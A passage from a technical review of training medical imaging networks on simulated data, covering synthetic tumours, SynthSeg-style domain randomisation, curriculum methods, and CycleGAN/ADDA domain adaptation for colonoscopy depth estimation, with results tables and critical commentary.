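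Soylu and Oelze trained a network that had to tell two phantoms apart after a change in the scanner's pulse frequency, focus or output power. They recorded 1,007 frames of each phantom at one setting for training, and 10 at each of the other settings for calibration. *Machine-to-Machine Transfer Function in Deep Learning-Based Quantitative Ultrasound* extends the method from settings to whole machines, but requires the machines' frequency ranges to overlap. If the training machine records almost nothing at 8 MHz, multiplying its signal cannot recover what the hospital machine would detect there.

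All these training data came from real scanners. In principle, a developer could use the same division to match a simulator to a device by simulating a phantom, scanning the real one and taking the ratio. This would correct the system response but not mistakes in how the simulator models tissue.

Calibration can also hide errors. If a simulator omits scatter, a developer can raise its starting intensity until it matches one plastic block, but the match will fail for a thicker patient. The simulated trial in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* avoided this by using a Monte Carlo model of a commercial machine, built from the published specifications with no parameters fitted to force agreement. Any agreement with real images is therefore a prediction, although the model may match a particular machine less closely.

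### Adding disease

A developer can copy anatomy from a real CT scan, but disease is harder to obtain because a healthy person's scan doesn't show how their liver would look with a tumour. Scans of real tumours exist, but an expert has to outline each tumour. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation*, counted only about 200 public CT scans with outlined liver tumours. Tumours also vary widely in brightness. About a minute after an injection of contrast dye, the common liver cancer they studied is on average 11 HU darker than the surrounding liver, but individual tumours range from 98 HU darker to 61 HU brighter.

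Hu and colleagues wrote rules, with advice from radiologists, for drawing tumours into CT scans of healthy livers:

1. **Location.** An existing network outlines the liver. The program picks a random point in it and rejects the point if a blood vessel lies within the tumour's radius, since vessels do not usually run through these tumours. It counts anything more than 15 HU brighter than the average liver as a vessel.
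2. **Texture.** The program fills a block with random noise. The average is at least 10 HU below the liver's, and the spread is the same as the liver's. It then stretches and blurs the noise so that the grain looks like tissue.
3. **Shape.** It draws an ellipsoid, distorts it at random and softens its edge.
4. **Blending.** Each point becomes a mixture of liver and tumour. At the soft edge, where the tumour's share is one half, a liver value of 110 HU and a tumour value of 70 HU give 90 HU.

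Two finishing steps push the surrounding tissue outwards, as a growing tumour does, and brighten the rim to imitate the capsule around some tumours.

The researchers trained networks on 116 CT scans with healthy livers, and the program drew new tumours into these scans during training. They also trained the same networks on 101 scans with real, hand-outlined tumours. They then compared the two versions' Dice scores on real tumours in scans kept out of training.

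| Network | Trained on real tumours | Trained on simulated tumours |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.576 | 0.598 |
| Swin UNETR, tiny | 0.559 | 0.551 |
| Swin UNETR, small | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| Swin UNETR, base | 0.590 | 0.559 |

Training on simulated tumours gave slightly better results than training on real ones with one network design and slightly worse results with the other, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference for the Swin networks. These results, on scans of real patients, are much closer to Real2Real than earlier attempts were. A U-Net trained on lesions simulated with an older method designed for COVID-19 scored 0.328 on the same tumours.

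In a separate experiment, the full method had a Dice score of 0.551, which fell to 0.439 when the synthetic tumours were drawn without the distortion and the soft edge. Leaving out only the tiniest synthetic tumours had little effect on the Dice score (0.526), but the network then found 33% of small real tumours instead of 62%.

The method did use some knowledge of real tumours. The researchers adjusted the simulation settings after comparing simulated and real tumours by eye, and the network that outlined the liver had trained on human outlines. The method reduces the need for human outlines of tumours, which are the expensive ones to produce.

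Hu and colleagues also asked two medical professionals to sort 50 scans into real and simulated. The one with 15 years' experience chose to judge 31 and was right on 71% of them, while the one with six years' experience judged 49 and was right on only 27%. Someone who could see no difference would be right about half the time. The second reader's much lower score suggests that the simulated tumours did look different, and that this reader mistook the difference for a sign of real disease. The researchers instead take the result as evidence of realism.

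Later work found that the rules do not carry over well to other organs. *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024) added tumours drawn by Hu's method to real training data. This improved the outlining of kidney tumours but gave lower scores for pancreatic tumours than real data alone. The paper promotes a rival method, a diffusion model (covered in a later section), so its choice of comparison is not neutral. Still, the result is plausible, because Hu's rules describe one type of liver cancer. To simulate another tumour, a developer has to work with specialists again to establish its typical brightness, shape and position.

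### Limits of realism

Computing time restricts many simulators. Bauer and colleagues needed about three minutes to simulate each ultrasound image, or more than three days for all 1,530. *Deep Learning for Ultrasound Speed-of-Sound Reconstruction* (2022) uses a two-dimensional simulator because a three-dimensional one would need too much computing power and memory. Its training data therefore lack the echoes that a real probe picks up from tissue in front of and behind the image plane.

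Other effects are missing because nobody has modelled them. When Jungreuthmayer and colleagues varied the X-ray tube's settings, the error on the chest phantom generally rose with voltage and current, and the highest error was almost eight times the lowest. They attribute this to scatter and to details of the detector that their simulator omits. The first version of DeepDRR did not model metal, an omission that matters in operations that use many screws and instruments.

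A simulated X-ray also can't be sharper than the CT scan it comes from. The CT scans in Gao and colleagues' hip study had a resolution of 0.5 to 1.0 mm, while a modern X-ray detector has pixels of about 0.2 mm. The loss is small in practice because developers usually shrink images before training. A C-arm image shrunk to 360 pixels across has pixels of about 0.8 mm, so the CT is nearly sharp enough. For the same reason, a finer CT may help little. When Jungreuthmayer and colleagues rescanned their head phantom with slices of 1 mm instead of 2 mm, visible artefacts shrank, but the average error fell by only about 3%. A finer CT may matter more for small fractures and fine calcium deposits, which a coarse CT may not show at all.

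## Domain randomisation: training on deliberately varied images

Domain randomisation does not need an accurate simulator. The developer only has to know which simulator settings may be wrong, such as tissue brightness or noise, and vary them at random between training images.

Formally, the developer looks for the model f that minimises

average over s ~ p of [ average over (x, y) ~ simulator(s) of loss(f(x), y) ]

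Here s is one complete choice of simulator settings, and p is the distribution from which the computer draws s. The simulator uses s to make an image x with its label y, and the loss measures how far the model's answer f(x) is from y. The computer approximates the average over many thousands of training steps, each time drawing new settings, making an image and adjusting the model slightly. Training on a simulator with fixed settings is the special case in which p always returns the same s. No real scan appears in the formula, so the result depends heavily on the developer's choice of p.

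The threshold program from the earlier section used a threshold of 120, halfway between the average brightness of tissue A (100) and tissue B (140). It misclassified 2.3% of simulated points but 15.4% of points on the hospital's brighter scanner. Suppose the simulator now adds a brightness offset to each scan, chosen at random between −30 and +30, with every value equally likely. The best fixed threshold is still 120, but its error rate now averages about 18%, ranging from 2.3% at an offset of zero to 42% at either extreme.

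The program could also measure the average brightness of a reference region that contains only tissue A, and call a point B if it is more than 20 brighter than this region. The offset is added to both values and cancels out, so the error is 2.3% at any offset. On the original simulator the two rules did equally well, and training could have ended with either. Under randomisation the fixed threshold's error is almost 16 percentage points higher, so training ends with the comparison. This rule also works for offsets outside the training range, such as +50.

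Domain randomisation does not protect against kinds of change that the simulator never made. If a scanner halves every brightness, noise included, tissue B is only 20 units brighter than tissue A. The program then misclassifies half of B, or 25% of all points.

### How SynthSeg makes its training images

SynthSeg, the network that outlines brain structures after training on label maps, is the best-known medical use of this idea. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023), in *SynthSeg*, give the full recipe, with formulas and ranges, for the random synthesis outlined earlier. For every training step, the program does the following:

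1. It picks one of 1,020 label maps and deforms it. It rotates the head by up to 20° about each axis, scales it by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2 and shifts it by up to 30 mm. It then draws random arrows on a coarse grid and smooths them into a bending motion that cannot tear or fold the tissue. In the resulting map L, L(v) is the name of the tissue at point v.
2. For each tissue k, it draws an average brightness μ_k evenly from 0 to 255 and a spread σ_k evenly from 0 to 35. It then draws the brightness of each point from the normal distribution of its tissue: G(v) ~ N(μ_L(v), σ²_L(v)). White matter may come out darker than grey matter in one image and brighter in the next.
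3. It imitates the uneven illumination of real MRI scans, known as a bias field, by multiplying the image by a smooth random pattern: G_B(v) = G(v) × exp(B(v)). Where B is 0.3, the image becomes 35% brighter, and where B is −0.3, it becomes 26% darker.
4. It rescales the brightness to run from 0 to 1 and raises every value to the power exp(γ), where γ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 0.4. At one standard deviation either way, a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes 0.27 or 0.69.
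5. It imitates the thick, widely spaced slices of many hospital scans. It chooses a slicing direction, a spacing between 1 and 9 mm, and a slice thickness between 1 mm and that spacing. It blurs the image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is about 0.73 times the thickness, resamples it at the chosen spacing, and interpolates back to a 1 mm grid.

The program also removes the skull and other tissue outside the brain from half of the images, because hospitals and researchers often do this before analysing a scan. It adds white matter lesions, which are common in older people, to half of the images.

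The network is a U-Net, a widely used design that processes an image at several scales and labels every point. Its training loss is one minus a version of the Dice score that accepts probabilities. Training ran for 300,000 steps, each on one new image, and took about seven days on one graphics card. The labels stay at 1 mm resolution even when the image simulates a scan with slices 7 mm apart, so the network learns to draw fine outlines on coarse scans.

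SynthSeg never trained on a real image, but its label maps came from scans of real people. Experts drew 20 of the maps by hand and software drew the other 1,000. Billot and colleagues also used labelled real scans of seven people to tune the ranges in the recipe and choose which version of the trained network to keep.

### Results on real scans

Billot and colleagues compared SynthSeg with an identical network trained on real T1-weighted scans, with two domain adaptation methods that retrain for each new kind of scan, and with SAMSEG, an older statistical program that fits the tissue brightness of each scan separately. The table gives average Dice scores.

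| Real test scans | Number | Trained on real T1 | Better adaptation method | SAMSEG | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, same collection as the hand-drawn training outlines | 15 | 0.91 | – | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T1, seven other collections | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T2 | 15 | – | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Proton density (another MRI type) | 8 | – | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| FLAIR (MRI with dark fluid), 5 mm slices | 2,393 | – | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
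| CT, 3 mm slices | 6 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The network trained on real scans scored three points higher than SynthSeg on the type of scan it was trained on. It could not handle the other scan types, whereas SynthSeg processed all of them without retraining. When the researchers artificially increased slice thickness from 1 mm to 7 mm, SynthSeg lost 3.8 points on average, half as much as SAMSEG.

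These scores are less precise than they look. Only the first and fourth rows of the table use hand-drawn reference outlines. For the others, the researchers ran FreeSurfer on a T1 scan of the same person and checked the result by eye. FreeSurfer's own Dice score is only 0.85 to 0.88, so Billot and colleagues treat everything above 0.85 as equally good. Most of SynthSeg's training label maps were also made automatically, so it learned similar outlining conventions, which may favour it over SAMSEG. This doesn't explain its lead over the adaptation methods, which had the same training outlines, or its lead on the proton density scans, which had hand-drawn reference outlines. The CT result is based on six people.

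Another of their tests depends less on the drawing conventions. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The researchers measured its volume in 50 patients and 50 healthy people and expressed the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The difference was 1.38 with FreeSurfer on sharp T1 scans. On 5 mm FLAIR scans of the same people, it was 1.24 with SynthSeg and only 0.53 with SAMSEG.

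### Which kinds of variation matter

Billot and colleagues then retrained SynthSeg with parts of the recipe changed or missing, and measured the average change in Dice score on real scans.

| Change to the training images | Change in Dice points |
|---|---|
| Resolution matched to each target | −1.4 |
| Resolution and tissue brightness matched to each target | −2.6 |
| Average brightness from 10 to 240, spread from 1 to 25 | about 0 |
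| Average brightness from 50 to 200, spread from 1 to 15 | −2.1 |
| No uneven illumination | −3.7 |
| No deformation of the anatomy | −4.3 |

The first two rows are surprising, because these networks trained on images that resembled their test scans more closely and still did worse. Billot and colleagues suggest that random settings reduce the effect of the simulator's false assumptions, for example that brightness within each tissue follows a normal distribution. They also cite other studies in which variation beyond the realistic range improved results. "Realism" here meant only matching the brightness and resolution of a type of scan, so the experiment did not test whether a proper simulation of MRI physics would help.

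The exact brightness ranges mattered little as long as they covered the brightnesses found in real scans. Narrowing them slightly made no difference, but narrowing them further, which may have excluded some of those brightnesses, lowered performance by about two points.

Training on a single label map gave Dice scores of 0.68 to 0.80, depending on the test set, and most scores stopped improving after five hand-drawn maps. Adding the 1,000 automatic maps, many from older people and people with Alzheimer's disease, raised scores by about two points on the two test sets with similar patients, and by 4.7 points for the 30 people with the largest ventricles. Randomly bending the 20 hand-drawn maps evidently did not produce maps of badly shrunken brains, so that anatomy still had to come from real people.

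### Networks derived from SynthSeg

The same method has produced tools for other tasks. Gopinath and colleagues describe SynthStrip, which separates the brain from the rest of the head, and SynthSR, which turns a scan of any type into a sharp T1-like one. SynthSR needs real T1 scans as training targets, because label maps lack the fine detail the network must produce. SynthMorph, which aligns two scans, also works when its training label maps show random blobs made from smooth noise instead of anatomy. This version can align scans of any part of the body, but is slightly worse on brains than the version trained on brain maps.

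Newborn brains are hard to segment because their grey and white matter have the opposite contrast to an adult's on T1 scans. *Comprehensive analysis of synthetic learning applied to neonatal brain MRI segmentation* (2023) found that networks trained in the SynthSeg style gave very consistent outlines on T1 and T2 scans of the same infant. They also reproduced systematic errors in the reference outlines much less than a network trained on real scans did, probably because simulated images match their labels exactly. If the reference outlines in real scans are consistently one voxel too far out, a network trained on those scans learns to draw them there. In a simulated image, the visible edge moves with the outline, so the network learns to follow the edge. This can lower its Dice score when the reference outlines used for testing contain the error.

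More recent work combines real and simulated images. *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (Hoffmann, Zöllei and Dalca, 2025) presents BabySeg, which outlines the brains of infants and young children. Each training example consists of one to four images of the same child. Half of the time, these include one or two real scans, whose brightness values the program remaps with a random smooth curve. The program simulates the remaining images from the label map. The real scans supply features that are hard to simulate, and the simulated images keep the network from depending on one type of scan.

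The researchers tested BabySeg on two collections not used in its training, one of newborns and one of children up to five years old, some of them four years older than any child in the training data. BabySeg was generally among the two best methods. Each of the other methods had average Dice scores well below 0.70 in several tests, but BabySeg had none. The other methods also used simulated images, and BabySeg has a new network design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the mixture of real and simulated images contributed.

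### Random brightness against simulated physics

Fetal brain MRI allows a direct comparison of randomisation and realism. The fetus moves during the scan, so software has to assemble a three-dimensional image from many separate slices, and the image's appearance depends on the software. In *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Generalization in Fetal Brain MRI Segmentation*, Zalevskyi, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used three sets of 40 real scans. Two sets came from the same hospital but were assembled with different software, and the third came from another hospital. The researchers trained each kind of network on each set in turn, or on images simulated from its label maps, and tested it on the other two.

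| Training images | Average Dice score |
|---|---|
| Physics simulation with realistic tissue properties | 0.633 |
| Physics simulation with random tissue properties | 0.683 |
| Random brightness (SynthSeg) | 0.722 |
| Real scans | 0.730 |
| Random brightness with subdivided tissues (FetalSynthSeg) | 0.749 |

The physics simulator calculates the MRI signal from published tissue properties and the scanner's settings. Randomising the tissue properties improved its results by five points, and abandoning the physics added another four. Speed explains part of the difference. The physics simulator takes almost five minutes per image, so the researchers prepared 6,000 images in advance, while the other methods made a new image in about a second at every training step. When FetalSynthSeg was also limited to 6,000 images, it was still 3.9 points ahead.

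FetalSynthSeg extends SynthSeg by varying brightness over smaller regions of the simulated brain. Fetal label maps name only seven tissues, so a simulated brain has large uniform areas that a real one lacks. The researchers merged the tissues into four groups and used the brightness of the real scan to divide each group into smaller regions, each with its own random brightness. The real images determine where brightness varies, but the network never trains on them. Gains levelled off at about six regions per group. Without this step, training on images with random brightness gave slightly worse results than training on real scans.

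In the main test, the researchers trained on 120 scans from an international competition and tested on 348 fetuses, some imaged with scanners and scan types absent from training. The table compares FetalSynthSeg with the same network trained on real T2 scans, with one trained on an equal mixture of real and simulated images, and with the winner of the 2024 competition. It omits a set from a hospital in Vienna because the competition's training data included scans from there.

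| Real test scans | Number | Real only | Half real, half simulated | FetalSynthSeg | 2024 winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2, Lausanne | 40 | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| T2, London, weak magnet | 20 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| T2, London, research project | 248 | 0.841 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| T1, London, research project | 208 | 0.437 | 0.781 | 0.801 | 0.233 |

Training on simulated images had no advantage over training on real ones for T2 scans. It helped on T1 scans, which were absent from the training data and on which the real-only network lost about half of its score. The paper's text states that every model except FetalSynthSeg fell below 0.25 on T1 scans, but its results show this only for the three outside models. The mixed network came within about two points of FetalSynthSeg, so a developer who has some real scans can use both kinds of data. The reference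 outlines for the T1 scans came from T2 scans of the same fetuses and were often imprecise, so the 0.801 may be an underestimate.

Zalevskyi and colleagues report that FetalSynthSeg does poorly in two conditions. Severe disease that changes the shape of the brain, for example by greatly enlarging the ventricles, lowered the scores of all the methods. In older fetuses, FetalSynthSeg made the outline of the cortex too smooth, because its training maps contained few fetuses of that age. Randomising brightness corrects neither problem, because both involve anatomy.

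Hoffmann's tutorial collects such results from 14 comparisons and ranks the randomised methods against their rivals on each dataset. A method that beats every rival on every dataset scores 100, and one that ranks in the middle scores about 50. SynthSeg scores 92.3 for adult brains, with an average gap of 0.3 Dice points to the best rival, and SynthStrip scores 98.0. Two methods for aligning scans score only 54.2 and 55.0, with gaps of 1.3 and 2.3 points. The ranking makes the approach look somewhat better than it is. Hoffmann helped develop several of the methods, and the figures come from their developers' own studies. Four of the five perfect scores come from comparisons with only one or two rivals.

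### How wide to randomise

If the range is too narrow, the program may still learn the wrong rule. Suppose the simulator for the threshold program varies the offset only from −5 to +5. The fixed threshold then misreads 2.7% of points and the comparison 2.3%, a difference so small that imperfect training could easily leave the program using the fixed threshold. It would then do as badly in the hospital as before.

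Too wide a range can destroy the signal. Suppose the simulator also draws the difference in brightness between the two tissues evenly from −40 to +40. In a quarter of the scans, the tissues are then less than 10 apart, and any rule based on brightness alone mislabels at least 30% of the points, so the program learns little from those scans.

SynthSeg's recipe produces such images too. Any given pair of its tissues is within 10 brightness levels of each other about 8% of the time. The network can tolerate this because it processes a large part of the head at once and can also use position and shape, which the deformation changes only moderately. A program that classifies single points lacks this information.

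Hoffmann advises developers to choose ranges that extend beyond the effects they expect in real data. In real MRI, for example, uneven illumination changes brightness by about 10 to 20%, and his suggested range goes up to 50%. Accuracy on real scans usually changes gradually around the best setting, so a developer doesn't have to find it exactly. Bending the anatomy moderately improves networks that align scans, but bending it too much makes them worse.

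Networks trained on wide ranges of variation also need to be larger. According to Hoffmann, an earlier network for aligning T1 scans used 16 to 32 filters (pattern detectors) per layer, while one trained on randomised images used 256. Training can take from a week to more than a month. He therefore recommends removing any variation that a simple calculation can remove, for instance by rescaling every scan to the same brightness range, and randomising only what remains.

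Some changes also alter the correct answer. A developer training a network to estimate age from brain scans cannot freely deform the anatomy, because stretching the ventricles makes a brain look older by an unknown amount. The label would still give the original age, creating the concept shift described earlier. Hoffmann recommends ordinary training on real scans for such tasks, unless the developer limits the changes carefully. Randomising brightness causes a related problem in CT, because the network learns to ignore the density information in CT values.

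The number of randomised settings matters as well as the range of each. Gopinath and colleagues warn that the amount of simulated data a network needs grows exponentially with the number of ways in which scans can vary. Contrast and resolution are manageable, but a tool for hospital archives would also have to cope with contrast dye, unfamiliar diseases, and different numbers of scans per patient, all at once. SynthSeg also leaves some effects out. It draws the noise at each point independently, whereas fast scanning methods produce noise that is stronger in some places than others and correlated between neighbouring points. Developers of networks that reconstruct MRI scans randomise the receiver coils and the noise directly, as a later section describes.

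### What theory adds

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) analyse the method mathematically for control problems, such as moving a robot without knowing the friction of the floor. They treat the simulator as a family of possible worlds with different physical parameters. They prove that, under mild conditions, a control program trained across this family can work in the real world without real training data, and they give limits on how far it falls short of the best possible program.

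Their analysis also shows that memory is important. A program that has a record of how the robot responded to earlier movements can adjust to the floor it is on, while one that uses only current data has to compromise between all floors. Similarly, the comparison rule in the threshold example can adjust to each scanner because its reference region shows the scanner's offset, while the fixed threshold is a compromise between scanners.

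The guarantee depends on the distribution of settings. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) uses one of Chen and colleagues' theorems to argue that with many continuous settings, uniform random draws almost never come close to reality. If a simulator has ten independent settings and each must fall within the right tenth of its range, only one draw in ten billion succeeds on average. The paper concludes that developers need strong prior knowledge to choose the distribution, and it favours training for the worst case instead of the average.

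SynthSeg works on thousands of hospital scans, although its 300,000 training images almost certainly include no close match for a particular scan, because it draws a separate brightness for more than 30 tissues. This is consistent with the argument above, which is about how likely the simulator is to reproduce reality. A network that has learned a rule like the comparison does not need an accurate copy. Developers still have to test on real data whether training will find such a rule for a new task.

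### Choosing the settings during training

A developer can let the randomisation ranges change as the model improves, instead of fixing them in advance. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* describes a robot hand that learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube this way. The ranges started narrow and widened whenever the control program performed well enough.

*Goldilocks-curriculum Domain Randomization and Fractal Perlin Noise* (Suzuki, Hanaoka and Sato, 2022) applies this idea to chest X-rays. Its simulator adds artificial pneumonia to normal X-rays by making cloudy patches from layers of random noise. Five settings control features such as the whiteness of the patch and the softness of its edge. After each round of training, a search program looks for settings at which the current model reaches a chosen target score, so that the new images are neither too easy nor too hard. The model then continues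 training on them.

The researchers tested the Goldilocks method on 101 real X-rays showing pneumonia that a radiologist had judged hard to spot. They scored each model by the average share of lesions it found as its false alarms rose from zero to one per image. The Goldilocks method scored 0.378, compared with 0.324 for ordinary randomisation with evenly drawn settings. About half of this gain came from a training algorithm less prone to forgetting earlier rounds. When both methods used the same standard algorithm, they scored 0.352 and 0.324, and each score varied by about 0.03 between repeats. The Goldilocks model also trained for up to ten rounds, which may account for some of its lead.

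The target score had a modest effect. Aiming for images on which the model scored 0.6 gave the best result (0.377), compared with 0.335 for harder images (target 0.3) and 0.357 for easier ones (target 0.7). The best model found about a third of the lesions at a rate of one false alarm per five images. The method also relied partly on real data, because the researchers used some of the labelled real X-rays to choose the target score and the number of rounds.

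Learn2Synth, a method that Hoffmann describes in his tutorial, uses labelled real scans more directly. It adjusts the ranges of the simulator while the network is training. In general, such methods alternate between two steps:

1. new network = network − a × (gradient of the loss on simulated images)
2. new settings = settings − b × (gradient of the new network's loss on real scans, with respect to the settings)

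The constants a and b control the size of each adjustment. The first step is ordinary training on simulated images. The second calculates how the network's error on the real scans would have changed if the simulator had used slightly different settings, then moves the settings in the direction that lowers the error. For example, if stronger blur in the simulated images would have made the network better on the real scans, the simulator blurs more from then on. Because the real scans influence the network only through a limited number of settings, the network has less opportunity to memorise them than if it trained on them directly. However, the training procedure is more complicated and requires labelled real scans, which many developers use simulation to avoid.

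## Domain adaptation and fine-tuning: using some real data

Learn2Synth needs labelled real scans, but most scans in a hospital archive have no labels. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses the unlabelled scans alongside the labelled simulated images, and changes either the images or the features that a network computes from them.

Colonoscopy is a common test case. A doctor guides a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel, looking for growths that may become cancer. *RealSynCol* (Lena, Milesi and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors miss an estimated 25% of these growths, mainly because they do not see the whole surface. Software that estimated the depth of every pixel (its distance from the camera) could map the bowel and show the areas the doctor had not seen.

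Training such software requires pictures with known depths. *SimCol3D* (Rau, Bano and colleagues, 2023) explains why nobody has them for patients. The laser and infrared scanners that measure depth in streets and rooms do not fit inside a colonoscope. Matching the video to an earlier CT scan fails because the bowel changes shape too much during the examination. Simulated pictures have known depths but lack the puddles, air bubbles and glare of a real bowel.

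### Translating images with CycleGAN

One remedy is to make each simulated picture look real while keeping its label. CycleGAN, an image-translation method from 2017, can learn to do this. *Structure-preserving Image Translation for Depth Estimation in Colonoscopy* (Wang, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) trained CycleGAN on simulated pictures and 16,756 frames from clinical colonoscopies.

CycleGAN consists of four networks. Generator G turns a simulated image a into a realistic one, G(a), and generator F turns a real image b into a simulated-looking one, F(b). Discriminator D_B estimates the probability that an image is a genuine real one, and D_A does the same for simulated images. The first part of the loss is

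L_GAN(G, D_B) = average over b of log D_B(b) + average over a of log(1 − D_B(G(a)))

Training adjusts D_B to raise this value and G to lower it. If D_B gives real images a probability of 0.9 and translated images a probability of 0.2, the value is −0.33. If G improves until D_B gives every image 0.5, the value falls to −1.39. F and D_A have a corresponding loss, L_GAN(F, D_A).

A generator could achieve a low value by ignoring its input and always producing the same convincing bowel. The cycle-consistency term discourages this by requiring that a translation there and back restores the original:

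L_cyc = average over a of |F(G(a)) − a| + average over b of |G(F(b)) − b|

Here |·| is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The full loss is λ_GAN × [L_GAN(G, D_B) + L_GAN(F, D_A)] + λ_cyc × L_cyc. The weights λ_GAN and λ_cyc set the balance between realism and faithfulness. After training, the developer needs only G to translate the whole simulated set.

Cycle consistency does not guarantee that every fold stays where it was. Wang and colleagues therefore added a term that uses the known depths. The light sits next to the camera, so near surfaces look brighter than far ones, and a faithful translation should preserve that relationship. They sort the pixels into 256 bands of depth and 256 bands of brightness and compute the mutual information:

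MI = Σ_i Σ_j (n_ij / N) × log(N × n_ij / (n_i × m_j))

N is the number of pixels, n_i is the number in depth band i, m_j is the number in brightness band j, and n_ij is the number in both. In a picture of four pixels, two near and two far, the mutual information (MI) is 0.69 if the near pixels are bright and the far ones are dark. MI is zero if each pair has one bright and one dark pixel. The aim is to keep MI high so that brightness still carries information about depth.

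### Aligning features with ADDA

ADDA (adversarial discriminative domain adaptation), another method from 2017, leaves the images alone and changes the network. It divides the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns the features into an answer. Training has three steps:

1. Train an encoder E_s and a classifier C on labelled simulated images in the usual way, then freeze both.
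2. Copy E_s to make E_r, the encoder for real images.
3. Alternate between adjusting a discriminator D to lower L_D and adjusting E_r to lower L_E.

The two losses are

L_D = −average over x_s of log D(E_s(x_s)) − average over x_r of log(1 − D(E_r(x_r)))

L_E = −average over x_r of log D(E_r(x_r))

where x_s is a simulated image, x_r an unlabelled real one, and D(·) the estimated probability that the features came from a simulated image. As L_E falls, the features of real images become harder to distinguish from simulated ones, so the classifier can work with them. To process a patient's scan, the developer runs E_r and then C.

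ADDA aligns features, which is easier than generating a convincing image, but nobody can check the result by eye. A person may notice that a translated image has lost a polyp, but cannot see that a diseased scan's features have become similar to those of healthy scans. The next section compares the scores of ADDA and CycleGAN on hip X-rays.

### Making real images look simulated

Translation can also run in the opposite direction. In *Unsupervised Reverse Domain Adaptation for Synthetic Medical Images via Adversarial Training*, Mahmood, Chen and Durr (2017) trained a depth network on 260,000 simulated pictures of the colon and then left it alone. A second network, T, turns each real frame x into a simulated-looking one before the depth network processes it. Its loss is

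L_T = sum over x of [−log(1 − D(T(x))) + λ × |T(x) − x|]

where D(·) is the estimated probability that an image is a transformed real one, not a simulated one. The first part rewards T for producing images that resemble the simulation. The second penalises large changes to the frame, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Mahmood and colleagues argue that translating real images to look synthetic suits medicine because the pattern of blood vessels differs between patients and gives no information about depth. A model that adds realistic vessels to synthetic images copies those of the patients in its training set. Removing vessels from real images is easier and produces more uniform results.

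The researchers tested the method on 1,400 real images of a pig colon fixed to a scaffold, using a CT scan to work out the true depths. The error, as a fraction of the range of depths, was 0.61 on the raw images and 0.32 on the transformed ones. It also fell from 0.38 to 0.23 on computer-rendered images of a colon phantom. For human colonoscopy video, the researchers could only judge the depth maps by eye. The method also alters the patient's own image during use, so any mistake in that step directly affects that patient's result.

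### Colonoscopy results on phantoms and patients

Rau and colleagues' 2022 SimCol3D competition tested depth estimation only on simulated images. The best of six teams had an average error of 0.3 mm in two bowels that also appeared in the training images, and 1.0 mm in a bowel that did not.

Real video was used only for a different task, estimating the camera's movement, with seven short sequences from three patients. Both teams that entered used CycleGAN to translate the real frames into the simulated style, then fed them to networks trained on simulated video. The estimated paths drifted severely, although some followed the broad shape of the reference path. The team that won on simulated video came second on real video, so the simulated test did not rank the two methods correctly.

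The reference paths were imperfect too. They came from software that tracks distinctive points between frames, and the organisers kept only the paths that looked plausible. This software failed on 93% of frames in one of the simulated colons, so the test probably favoured easy stretches of bowel.

For depth, the closest test data to images from real patients is a public set of images taken with a real colonoscope in a silicone colon. Wang and colleagues tested their translation method on it, as did Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Structure-to-Image*. The table gives the root mean square error in millimetres.

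| Training images | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, untranslated | 9.85 | 6.28 |
| Standard CycleGAN | 7.64 | – |
| CycleGAN with extra geometric losses (2020) | – | 7.27 |
| CycleGAN with the mutual information term | 7.21 | 6.90 |
| CycleGAN with a depth-consistency term | – | 8.33 |
| Images generated from depth maps | – | 4.65 |

In the first test, translation reduced the error by about a quarter, but in the second, the same method and two similar ones did worse than no translation. Wang and colleagues trained their depth network from scratch, whereas Yang and colleagues started from a general model already trained on large image collections. Such a model probably benefits less from realistic textures and loses more accuracy from distorted shapes. Yang and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, with a different set of real frames.

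Their own method starts from the depth map instead of the simulated picture, so the generator only has to add a plausible appearance to a given shape. One loss compares the direction each surface faces before and after translation, and another compares edges and fine lines such as blood vessels. Depth values in the public datasets change in small steps, which leave contour lines in the generated images, so the researchers first used a network to estimate smoother depth maps. They acknowledge that errors in those estimates bias the training data.

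A silicone colon may be a poor test of methods that adapt to living tissue. Wang and colleagues found that all their versions did similarly well on it. They looked for larger differences in clinical video, where they had no measurements and judged the results by eye. The network trained on untranslated images reconstructed glare as if it were part of the tissue's shape, and translation largely corrected this. Their method still produced false relief where blood vessels were prominent.

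Lena and colleagues instead improved the simulation, using CT scans of ten patients, vessel patterns copied from clinical images, and simulated glare. On the silicone colon, a depth network trained on their images had an error of 4.6 mm, compared with 5.7 mm for one trained on the competition's images and 11.7 mm for one trained on images of the silicone colon itself. The last network did worst mainly because it learns depth from how the picture changes as the camera moves, and the camera in the silicone videos had moved only 0.06 mm between frames.

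Their experiment with glare shows that a simulated test can mislead. On a simulated bowel kept out of training, the network had an error of 6.0 mm when its training images included glare and 5.7 mm when they did not. On clinical images, however, the researchers saw fewer false shapes around bright reflections when training had included glare. They also fine-tuned a general depth model on their simulated images, which cut its error on the simulated bowel from 9.0 to 0.9 mm. The training and test images came from the same simulator, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be on patients.

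### When translation adds or removes disease

A discriminator compares whole collections of images, including how often each feature appears in them. If half of the simulated images show a tumour but only 5% of the real ones do, a translator must erase tumours from 45 of every 100 simulated images to match the real collection.

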